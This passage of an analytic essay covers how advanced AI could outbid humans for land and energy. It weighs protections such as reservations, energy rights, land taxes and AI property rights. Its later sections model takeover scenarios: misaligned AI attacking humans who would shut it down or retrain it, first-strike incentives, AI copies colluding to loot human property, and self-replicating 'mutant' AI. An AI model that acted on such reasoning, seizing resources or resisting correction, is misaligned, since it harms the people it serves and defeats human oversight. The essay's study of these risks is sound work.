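Saving matters as much as selling. Suppose wealth earns 20% a year, and humans spend 5 percentage points of that while AI systems reinvest everything. Assume also that AI already owns most of the wealth, so the economy as a whole grows at about 20%, and that land keeps its share of output, so rents grow at 20% as well. With continuous compounding, human wealth grows e^15-fold in a century, or about 3.3 million-fold. Rents grow e^20-fold, or about 485 million-fold. So humans are millions of times richer and can afford only 1/148 as much land. If their spending used to cover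 enough farmland for eight billion people, it now covers enough for 54 million at today's yields. (With interest added once a year instead, the ratio is about 1/70.)

Refusing to cut back would make matters worse. If people kept renting the same amount of land as at the start, their rent would rise by 20% a year, as fast as their investments grow, so their savings would cover twenty years' rent in this case and then run out. People who owned the land they lived on would pay no rent. Even if they spent all the income from their land, they would still own all of it a century later.

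Nobody knows whether AI is more patient than people, and it may vary between systems. But only some AI systems need to be patient, because the ones that save most will end up with most of the wealth. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists greater patience and superior productivity as ways for machines to gain resources without breaking any rules.

Even if people lost land and energy to AI, they might not starve. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to seem beneficial at first, because it makes goods cheaper and uses little that people want. Later, they expect land and energy to become expensive, and more and more people to decide they can't afford the space and education they want for enough children to replace themselves. Even without famine, a population that shrank by a quarter each generation would fall by more than 90% in nine generations.

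### Who inherits the capital?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this was wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated economy. In the past, accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages, because each worker could only use so many tools. Once robots can do all the work, capital no longer needs workers, so its returns stay high and this check on inequality disappears.

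Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The bottom half of American households own about 1% of those shares. If everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same returns after full automation, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest income Gini coefficient ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

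Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But most of a typical house's value comes from the building and from having other people nearby, neither of which is useful for a data centre. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at $920 an acre. At that price, the 6,000 square metres that feed an average person today would cost about $1,400. Montana pasture is dry, so a person would need more of it, but it is still very cheap compared with what an economy crowded with machines might pay.

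According to Trammell and Patel, the Earth will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and bind themselves to keep doing so. Investors who take too little risk fall behind and those who take too much are ruined, so in the long run nearly all wealth belongs to people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule, a formula for making the logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible. Family trusts and charitable foundations fit this description well. American law requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

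Trammell and Patel's reasoning about who saves most fits AI systems even better than people, and several critics complain that their essay mostly leaves AI systems out. The essay does mention that AI may find it easier than humans to commit to a policy, but the heirs it describes are human. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AI will know better than people which kinds are worth owning. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, argues that if AI is allowed to own capital, the best returns will go to AI systems that somebody has told to seek them. This seems right, and it follows from Trammell and Patel's reasoning. Banning AI from owning property wouldn't necessarily help the landless, though, because obedient AI systems could seek the same returns for a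 few rich families. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a similar case in which rich people enhance themselves with technology until they are, for economic purposes, another species.

Zvi also doubts that inequality is the problem, and asks why it should matter that somebody else owns a galaxy if everyone has a wonderful life. Zvi's better answer is that wealth turns into political power. If it didn't, a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable. If the economy grew 64-fold, a tax of 1.6% would raise as much as the whole world produces today. But that revenue would buy today's standard of living only if necessities hadn't risen much in price, and rising rents would make food and housing much more expensive.

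The economist Brian Albrecht makes a different criticism in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He agrees that capital's share of income may rise a lot, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but argues that it reaches 100% only if machines replace workers perfectly or capital keeps growing forever. Capital stops growing once its returns no longer cover its loss of value plus the 3% to 5% a year that savers want in return for waiting. Rapid progress raises the returns needed because it makes older chips obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value each year, so a chip would have to earn about a third of its price annually to cover that loss and the return savers want.

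Albrecht is right that extreme results need extreme assumptions, but people can lose their land long before labour's share reaches zero, and even if capital stops growing. In the last row of the table above, the machines stop multiplying at 8 because they run out of land, and the humans are still gone. Albrecht's model holds the number of workers fixed, so it can't show whether they could afford to eat. It also assumes that savers stay about as impatient as people are now. An AI willing to save for a return of 0.1% would keep building long after human investors had stopped.

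### Would automation really raise rents?

Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time first. If the economy doubled every year or two, that could mean little more than a decade.

Even a low share wouldn't protect tenants, because rents rise in step with output if the share stays the same. If output grew 64-fold and land prices rose in proportion, the $1,400 plot would cost $87,000.

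It isn't certain that land would keep its share. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, studies an economy with three goods: an automated good that gets ever cheaper, a good in fixed supply, such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume or use to make the automated good. The rent on the fixed good is

rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of the basic resource, and qX is how much of it goes into making the automated good. β and γ are how strongly people want the fixed good and the basic resource. If β and γ are equal, M is 10 and people spend 5 on automated goods, the rent is 5. If automation makes those goods so cheap that people spend only 2 on them, they have more left to bid for land, and the rent rises to 8. But if low prices lead people to buy so much more that they spend 7, the rent falls to 3. Rents stay the same only if spending on automated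 goods stays the same.

So cheap robots don't necessarily make land expensive. The equation is sound, since whatever people don't spend on one thing they spend on another. But automated goods take no land to produce in Song's economy, while real ones need mines, factories and solar farms. If people or machines bought vastly more of these goods, they would have less money left to bid for land, but producing the goods would take more land. The second effect would probably be much larger on a planet filling up with industry.

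Song also finds that each person's share of the fixed good's use is a weighted average of the share they own and their share of purchasing power from other sources. With equal weights, humans who owned 10% of the land but had only 1% of the other purchasing power would use 5.5% of it. They would choose to let AI use the rest of their land because they would want other things too.

Song also shows that dividing one kind of asset equally can increase overall inequality if the unequal division was offsetting inequality in another kind. If humans owned most of the land and AI owned most of everything else, splitting the land equally would leave humans with no more land than AI and less of everything else.

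Owning computer chips is less reliable protection. In Song's model, a fixed stock of computing hardware loses nearly all its rent as better technology gets more work out of it, unless there is a hard limit on how much that hardware can do. Farmland is harder to make obsolete, at least for people who depend on it for food.

### What AI has done to prices so far

The clearest example of AI outbidding people is memory chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Shipments grew about 4%, so each unit of memory cost roughly four and a half times as much. The contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

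*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the effect on buyers, using forecasts from the research firm IDC. AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 and another 16.5% more in 2027. Phone makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects that to fall to about 180 million in 2027. It also expects Android shipments to fall by 15.8% that year, and iPhone shipments by only 2.8%. As in Korinek's model, the poorest buyers are dropping out first, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

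Korinek and Stiglitz expected AI to begin by using scarce things that people care little about, such as silicon. Silicon is plentiful, but there are too few factories to turn it into memory, which people also want. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited memory sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said the remark had been taken out of context.

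The effect on household electricity prices is much smaller. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) gives a preliminary average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour for July 2026. If data centres raised that price by the estimated 2.1%, they added about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or around $3.40 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. The public seems to expect a larger effect. According to USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026), more than one in ten online searches about electricity prices also mention AI.

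The price of memory rose more than fourfold while the price of electricity barely moved, because AI takes half of the memory but only a few per cent of the electricity. Power companies have also had time to keep up, since total demand is growing slowly. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports an official forecast of 2.2% growth for 2026, with 3.7% for the commercial sector, which includes data centres. New memory factories, by contrast, take years to build, and new capacity will probably serve AI and servers first.

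Neither case properly tests what would happen to land. IDC expects the memory shortage to ease somewhat in the second half of 2028 because manufacturers can build more factories, but the supply of land is fixed. If a shortage lasting a few years can push hundreds of millions of people out of the market for cheap phones, a permanent shortage of farmland would be much more dangerous, particularly as people can put off buying a phone but not food. So far, though, AI's share of land is tiny, and the electricity figures show that people hardly notice a buyer of that size.

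### Land that people cannot sell

Korinek and Stiglitz propose three ways to protect people who would otherwise lose out. The most direct is to forbid humans to sell their land to AI, which would create what they call a human "reservation" in a world run by machines. People who farm their own land don't care what it would sell for, so rising prices can't drive them off it.

If humans kept all of today's farms and pasture, which take up about a third of the world's land, solar panels could cover only the other two-thirds. This would reduce the machine economy's maximum size on Earth by about 0.6 of a doubling, so an economy that doubled every year would reach its land limit seven months sooner. That is a small sacrifice for an AI that can expand into space afterwards, but a larger one for an AI that could never leave Earth.

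The ban would also have to cover 99-year leases paid in advance and mortgages that the owner has no hope of repaying, since both are effectively sales. Short leases are safer, since the owner collects the higher rent and gets the land back. Trammell and Patel suggest capping how much people can spend each year, so that they can't use up the wealth their descendants will need. They also mention the "fee tail", which kept an estate in the family by preventing the heir from selling it. Most Western countries abolished it one or two centuries ago.

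A reservation also protects only people who have a share in it, so freezing today's ownership wouldn't be enough. Everyone would need a share, including people not yet born, and shares would shrink if the population grew. Owning land wouldn't keep out the machines' waste heat either.

### Rights to energy

Owning a field protects people because the field is still there next year, but resources like oil get used up. For those resources, Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent rights to a yearly supply.

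Guaranteeing people the 19 terawatts they already use would take nothing from machines at first. In an economy of 1,200 terawatts, it would be only 1.6% of the supply, and if that economy doubled every year, it would add that much in about eight days. Giving everyone the energy use of a wealthy American would take around 200 terawatts, a sixth of the total, which the economy would add in about three months.

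A right to a fixed number of kilowatt-hours is better than a fixed sum of money, because it doesn't lose value when energy gets expensive. But people without land would have to trade some of that energy for food, and if land were scarce enough, they might go hungry even with plenty of energy. Growing food indoors under lamps would reduce this risk, but it would use a great deal of power because plants turn so little of the light into food.

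### An income that follows the price of land

The third proposal is to pay people an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. It is easier to introduce than a reservation because it doesn't require dividing up the land, and people can spend the money however they like. The difficulty is choosing which prices the income should follow.

Suppose someone lives on $10,000 a year and spends $3,000 on things that depend mainly on land, such as food and housing, and $7,000 on machine-made goods. Land then becomes ten times as expensive, and machine-made goods become 90% cheaper. The same purchases now cost $30,700. But if land makes up only 5% of all spending in the economy, the general price level has fallen by about 40%. A government that tied the income to general inflation would cut it to $5,950, and people living on it would starve even though the inflation statistics were accurate.

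The payments would also have to adjust quickly to rising prices, because people can't put off buying food for a year as they can with a laptop. An allowance that covered the cost of a memory chip in October 2025 would have covered only 18% of it eleven months later.

The money could come from a tax on land. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that when machines can replace workers, the gains eventually go to the owners of whatever remains in fixed supply, and governments can tax a fixed resource without reducing the amount available. In the worked example, a tax that took half of all rent received by machines that own land and gave it to humans would support 1.7 units of people, the same as if humans owned half the land.

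Trammell and Patel object that a land tax can't raise more than the land earns, which is now about 5% of income, so it would do little to stop inequality from growing. But people can survive alongside extreme inequality. If output grew 64-fold and land still earned 5%, the rent would be more than three times the world's entire output today. If a government collected all of that rent and divided it equally among humans, together they could afford to rent all the land at any price, because their income would equal the total rent. Unlike robots, land also can't be moved to a country with lower taxes, though its owners can lobby for a lower rate.

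## Why would stronger AI respect human property?

A ban on selling land to AI, a right to energy or a tax on rent protects people only while somebody enforces it. If AI systems could defeat the police and armies that enforce property rights, people would keep their land only as long as those systems allowed it. AI that cared about people might let them keep it for their sake. Several writers argue that AI that didn't care about people would also let them keep it, because the AI would lose more than it gained by taking the land.

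### One law for everybody

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has little work to offer and doesn't need to share the locals' tastes, but does need them to respect a foreigner's savings. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably in a world they hardly understood if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people.

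Hanson's post doesn't explain why robots would keep applying that law to people who had become useless to them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a response to Hanson, gives two reasons. Law works because a very large group has promised to side with anyone whom a stronger party attacks. Whoever wants to loot a minority has to get most of that group, weighted by power, to switch sides at the same time, and anyone they approach can report them. A successful raid also sets a precedent, because the looters then belong to a smaller group that is known to rob minorities and could rob any of them next.

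Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because seizing Alaska would make other Americans stop trusting their own property rights, and the economy would collapse. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi concludes that humans should let AI systems own property so that they come to rely on the same property system as people.

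Even a small fear of being next could deter AI systems from seizing human property. Suppose they own a hundred times as much as humans. Dividing up everything humans own would make each AI 1% richer, so taking part would be a mistake if it raised an AI's own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. On this reasoning, people get safer as their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

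But AI systems may not see the looting of humans as a threat to themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that an obvious dividing line makes looting easier, because everyone on one side can expect the others on that side to join in, and can treat the raid as a special case that won't happen again. The line between humans and machines is very obvious. People slaughter billions of farm animals a year without worrying that they will be next, because the law has never counted animals as owners. The post recommends a wide range of robots and human-machine hybrids to blur the line, and warns against giving humans and machines separate laws. This advice counts against the human "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz propose, which would draw such a line on the map to protect people from being outbid.

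The argument also depends on there being many AI systems of similar strength. A million copies of one system with the same goals could easily agree to take people's property, and would have little reason to fear each other afterwards.

### What can AI own today?

AI can't currently own anything. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law gives AI systems no rights or duties and treats them as the property of the companies that make them. If an AI agent makes a deal on its own behalf, the other side can break it without penalty, and the AI's owner can take the proceeds, retrain the system or delete it.

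Practically every country lets corporations own property, make contracts and sue, so being non-human is not in itself a legal obstacle to doing these things. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering an "electronic person" status for the most advanced robots, but the EU never created one. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes that AI agents which ask for autonomy should own themselves and be able to enter contracts, but concedes that this would probably be very unpopular.

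Salib and Goldstein would give AIs a shorter list of rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them. They would not give AIs the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because each of these could make AI much stronger or harder to assess. The proposal is meant to protect humans, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

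### Turning a fight into trade

Salib and Goldstein first consider humans and a misaligned AI under today's law. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what people want. They define an "attack" as anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so humans attack an AI when they switch it off or retrain it. Each cell of the payoff table lists the humans' payoff first.

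| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Humans do better by attacking whatever the AI does. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AI doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

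Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A treaty not to fight doesn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving the AI only a right not to be switched off. Humans would lose roughly as much from that right as the AI gained, so the AI could expect them to withdraw it.

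Courts can enforce small bargains, though. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. Without contracts, each side would be tempted to take what the other delivered and give nothing back. With contracts, cheating leads to a lawsuit, so both deliver, and each gains 3. A successful attack would gain 5,000 but end all future trade. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

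The sum leaves out discounting, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. An endless series of daily bargains is worth more than 5,000 to any AI with a discount rate below about 22% a year. With only one bargain a year, the rate has to be below 0.06%. So the patience that helps AI buy up land would also give it a reason to keep trading.

A bigger problem is that the model ends once the winner of a war collects 5,000. A real winner would keep the farms and power stations and go on earning from them. At a return of 20% a year, property worth 5,000 brings in 1,000 a year, nearly as much as the 1,095 from daily bargains. If the machine economy doubled every year, the same property would bring in 5,000 in the first year alone, and trade with humans would have to become much more valuable to match that. On the other hand, the model understates the value of peace because it leaves out the 3,000 that each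 side gets from its own resources when nobody attacks. If that is included, trade only has to make up the other 2,000, which takes 667 bargains.

Even when peace pays better, each side still attacks if it expects the other to. Suppose a lasting peace is worth V to the AI, and the AI thinks humans will keep the peace with probability q. Keeping the peace then brings it qV on average, and attacking brings 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). So it should keep the peace only if

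q > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

If the two sides expect 2,000 bargains, V is 6,000 and the AI has to be at least 50% sure it can trust humans. If they expect 5,000, V is 15,000 and 9% is enough. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AI is dangerous, because humans would show they meant it by giving up some control over a system they could still dominate.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each group had things to sell that the other wanted, but it is uncertain whether people would have anything to sell that more capable AI wanted.

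Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human work is worthless to AI. People could still sell land and other resources to AI, but only until it had bought what it wanted. Like Noah Smith, they think human work could keep some value for a long time, provided that AI is short of computer chips rather than energy.

The rights that make an AI less likely to attack people also let it bid against them for farmland. In Korinek's model of two populations, humans survive if machines have no property rights, but machines that own land multiply until humans are a small minority. Denying AI the right to copy itself would help prevent both conflict and the loss of land, since it would slow the growth of the machine population, but it would be hard to enforce against any AI that could rent a server.

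### A promise to leave humans half

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when war destroys things they could have shared. For any war, there is some peaceful division both sides would prefer.

Suppose the world's resources are worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If humans have a 0.5 chance of winning and the winner takes everything, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side. Any deal that gives humans between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both, so they might agree on half each.

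Now suppose AI improves until humans' chance of winning is 0.05. War is then worth 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85, to AI, so it will no longer settle for half. Humans can get at most 0.15 without a fight. War is now worth less than nothing to them, so they would give in to almost any demand and may get nothing. This can happen even if the AI was sincere when it promised them half.

Suppose humans foresee that their chance of winning a fight against the AI will collapse next year, and they value each year 10% less than the one before. If the whole future is worth 1 to them, the first year is worth 0.1. The most the AI can offer them now is everything for that one year, but fighting now is worth 0.4. Humans therefore do better to attack now, and an AI that expects them to has a reason to attack first.

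Fearon points out that the weakening side in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in this way, and Fearon thinks the worry made them more willing to risk a war, though it probably didn't cause one by itself. For humans, striking early could mean switching the AI systems off or not building them.

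In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI and expects unusually fast shifts in power, because AI can gain abilities suddenly and may help to improve itself. This is in tension with Goldstein's own proposal for trade, because humans' chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 during the same years in which humans and AI strike their thousands of bargains. The AI may even use some of its earnings to fund that shift.

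In this model, slowing AI down can prevent a war without protecting people's property. With the same numbers, the AI can keep the peace through concessions for another year as long as humans' chance of winning falls by no more than about 7 percentage points in that year. If the whole decline were spread evenly over seven years and the AI gave humans enough in the meantime, they would never have a good reason to attack, but they would still end up with little or nothing.

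An advantage to striking first can also cause war, even with no shift in power. If whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time, each side needs at least 0.55 of what is in dispute to hold back, and those shares add up to 1.1, more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that this has ever been enough to start a war on its own, but cyberattacks that take seconds might make the advantage of surprise larger than it was for armies that moved by train. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in first strikes as in wars over a shift in power.

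The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chances at 0.7, each demands at least 0.6 of the resources, so no split satisfies both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, and Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans. Goldstein expects worse misjudgments with AI, since nobody has fought such a war and multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of fighting ability.

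All of this assumes that humans could fight back. One reader of *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, a post introducing Goldstein's paper, compared people to ants and doubted that ants would be much safer if they learned to bargain with humans. Goldstein agrees that the theory doesn't apply to AI that is dramatically stronger than people. It covers the period before such AI exists, when people can still affect what comes afterwards.

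### What could make the promise hold?

Fearon compares countries without a common government to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein would, in effect, make humans and AIs business partners, so that neither wants the other dead. That works as long as the partnership is worth more to the AIs than the property they could take. Otherwise someone has to enforce human property rights, and Hanson's robots can do that only if enough of them would side with the humans.

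The rising side can also give up some of its strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to remove the motive for a preventive war. An AI could likewise accept an off switch or limits on its growth. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, but warns that an off switch is hard to bargain over because it changes the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch has less to bargain with in the next negotiation.

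Humans could make attacking them more harmful to AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI tried to take over, since people could do without those chips more easily than AI could. Suppose this raised AI's loss from fighting from 0.1 to 0.5. If AI had a 0.95 chance of winning, war would then be worth only 0.45 to it, less than the half it had agreed to. The threat would work only if AI believed people would carry it out rather than give in, and only until AI had factories people couldn't reach.

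Software might be able to make promises that people can't, because others can inspect its code. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes work on agents that can read each other's source code before they act. Such agents can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can check that the other's program will cooperate if its own does. In principle, an AI could show humans a program that was bound to leave them half of all resources. But the behaviour of today's systems comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and Hadfield and Koh stress that these systems' goals are opaque even to the people who build them.

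If AI systems ever learned to check each other's intentions while humans still couldn't, humans could be worse off. The case for a shared law rests partly on how hard it is to organise a raid when any recruit might be an informer. Systems with this ability would not have that difficulty.

### Two peoples and their treaties

The history of Native Americans offers a rough test, because they dealt for centuries with a state that grew much stronger than they were.

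In 1791, while Cherokee warriors were still fighting settlers in the American South, the United States signed the Treaty of Holston, in which it agreed to "solemnly guarantee" all the land that the Cherokee had not given up. Then the balance of power shifted. Georgia, which claimed part of that land, grew from about 83,000 inhabitants in 1790 to about 517,000 in 1830. By then prospectors had found gold in Cherokee country, and that year Congress passed a law to move Native peoples west of the Mississippi.

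The Cherokee had done much of what Hanson, Salib and Goldstein would advise. They traded with their neighbours, ran farms and mills, adopted a written constitution and took their case to the American courts. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson didn't enforce it. In 1835, a small faction of Cherokee signed away the nation's remaining eastern land for $5 million. The army drove out about 16,000 people in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

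This is close to Fearon's account of a promise that fails once power shifts. It also counts against the idea that robbing one group frightens every other owner. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery, and the winners saw no reason to doubt their new titles, because white Georgians could tell that the people at risk were a group they didn't belong to.

The Navajo were in a far weaker position when they got their land back. In 1864, the U.S. Army marched more than 8,000 of them to a camp in eastern New Mexico, where crops failed and about 2,000 people died. Feeding the survivors was expensive, and in 1868 the government signed a treaty that let them go home to a reservation of about 3.5 million acres. Later additions have brought it to more than 17 million acres, an area larger than West Virginia.

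The Navajo treaty probably lasted because few settlers wanted such dry country, and holding the Navajo elsewhere cost more than letting them return. In terms of the competition equations, the resource overlap was small. Outsiders wanted the oil, coal and uranium found there later, but they mostly got them through leases, and the Navajo kept the land. The Navajo had less say over how to use it. In the 1930s, the federal government made them give up around half of their sheep and goats, saying that overgrazing was ruining the soil.

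Other tribes lost treaty land without another war. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began to divide reservations into family plots, and about 48 million in 1934, when it stopped. The government sold much of the land as "surplus", and many families sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. In 1903, the Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could break a treaty on its own authority. Congress did not divide most of the Navajo reservation.

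These cases aren't conclusive evidence of what AI would do. Settlers and Native Americans were the same species, and some settlers objected to removal on moral grounds, so an AI without sympathy might behave worse. An AI that could move into space might have less use for anyone's land than Georgia did. But the treaties lasted when the land was unattractive or hard to take, and the Cherokee's trade, courts and signed guarantees didn't prevent their removal when their land was desirable and easy to take.

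### Losing property without a takeover

The division of the reservations was legal, and the owners had hardly any say in it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that something similar could happen to everyone. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts. A company needs staff and customers. If AI can do the work, the fighting and the administration, a government loses little by neglecting its people.

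Kulveit and colleagues describe the same process in the economy, the state and culture, and expect losses in one to speed up losses in the others. When companies earn their money from AI, they lobby for laws that suit it, and those laws make it easier to replace more people. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which affects what they vote for. Nobody has to plan any of this, and every AI involved may be doing what its owner asked.

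Governments now depend heavily on taxing people's work. In the United States, individual income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If wages collapsed, the money would have to come from the owners of machines and land, and the government would have the most reason to keep those owners happy. Some oil states already rely on revenue from a resource that needs few workers, and many of them give their citizens little say in government.

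A land tax can protect people or ruin them, depending on who gets the money. Suppose someone owns a plot and grows enough food there to feed one person, but the land would rent for five times what they could earn by working. A tax of 20% of the rental value would equal their full earnings from a full-time job, and a higher tax would force them to lease or sell. If the government shares the revenue among its citizens, the owner can afford to stay. If it spends the revenue on more data centres, the owner loses the land even though the government has broken no property law.

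Companies could similarly stop serving people. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for humans or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that make more copies than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. Even though everyone trades at market prices and nobody steals anything, the mutants spread until the whole economy consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero.

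There are good replies to the argument about governments, but they have limits. Norway gets a great deal of its revenue from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was a stable democracy before it found the oil, so its example mainly suggests that people should secure their rights while governments still need people. States also look after pensioners, who no longer work, but pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human.

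Loyal AI advisers could help people keep their property. If they were as capable as the systems working for governments and companies, they could warn people about a harmful tax law and help them vote it down. This would make slow, unnoticed loss much less likely, at least where people can still vote. But a government would still be under pressure to cut spending on people who produce nothing if it expected that spending to put it behind its rivals. Loyal advisers would also be less useful to people who had already sold their land and lost their jobs, because those people would have little to bargain with beyond their votes.

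It is therefore hard to say whether AI systems should also vote. Goldstein suggests letting them take part in democratic politics to make war less likely. Salib and Goldstein are undecided, and point out that foreign companies do business in countries where they have no vote, and that governments rarely tax them into ruin because the trade is worth too much. Human voters can protect human property only while they are the majority, and if every copy of an AI could vote, the copies would soon outnumber them. But if AI systems can't vote, human voters can tax away their property, which gives the AI systems another reason to want control of the government.

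## Does AI's dependence on humans protect them, and for how long?

Even an AI that could ignore every court and parliament would need people as long as they run the power stations and make the chips. If it let them all starve, it would soon stop running too. Butler expected machines to be kind to people for this reason. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao put the idea into equations in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) and found that an AI's need for people isn't enough to protect them. If people keep the power on for every AI system alike, a system that treats them well gains no advantage over one that doesn't.

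### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao count AI in "instances", each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a group of instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as one company's family of models. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

In a normal generation, each instance earns enough to pay for m instances in the next. It can spend all its earnings on copying itself, or give up a fraction c of them to do something useful for people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the instances that help people "aligned", whatever their motives, and f is their share of a lineage.

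The instances in a lineage share software and hardware, so a corrupted file or a power failure can take them all down at once. Such a failure happens with probability p. People then try to restore only the instances that helped them, and they judge each instance correctly with probability s. Each instance they restore adds h_H instances to the next generation. Autonomous restoration, the lineage's ability to recover without human help, adds another h_A for every instance.

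Growth compounds, so selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)]

The term multiplied by p covers failures, after which a lineage is restored more if it has helped more people. The term multiplied by 1 − p covers normal generations, when helping only slows the lineage's growth.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 50 generations (p = 0.02), helping costs a tenth of earnings (c = 0.10), people always judge correctly (s = 1) and the lineage can't restore itself (h_A = 0). The table shows lineages over 50 generations with one failure, using m = 1.5 and h_H = 1.

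| Share of instances that help people | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in the failure | Instances at the end for each one at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.485 | 0.1 | 26 million |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.2 | 32 million |
| 50% | 1.425 | 0.5 | 17 million |
| All | 1.35 | 1 | 2.4 million |

The most successful lineage helps 20% of the time. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure wipes it out, and one that always helps gets through the failure intact but grows too slowly the rest of the time.

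The general formula for the share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

where a negative result means zero and a result above 1 means 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The term containing 1 − s subtracts for the help that people give by mistake to instances that did nothing for them, and the term containing h_A/h_H subtracts for the lineage's ability to look after itself. With the same p and c as before, the favoured share is:

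| How often people judge correctly | AI can't restore itself | AI restores a tenth as much as people | AI restores a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
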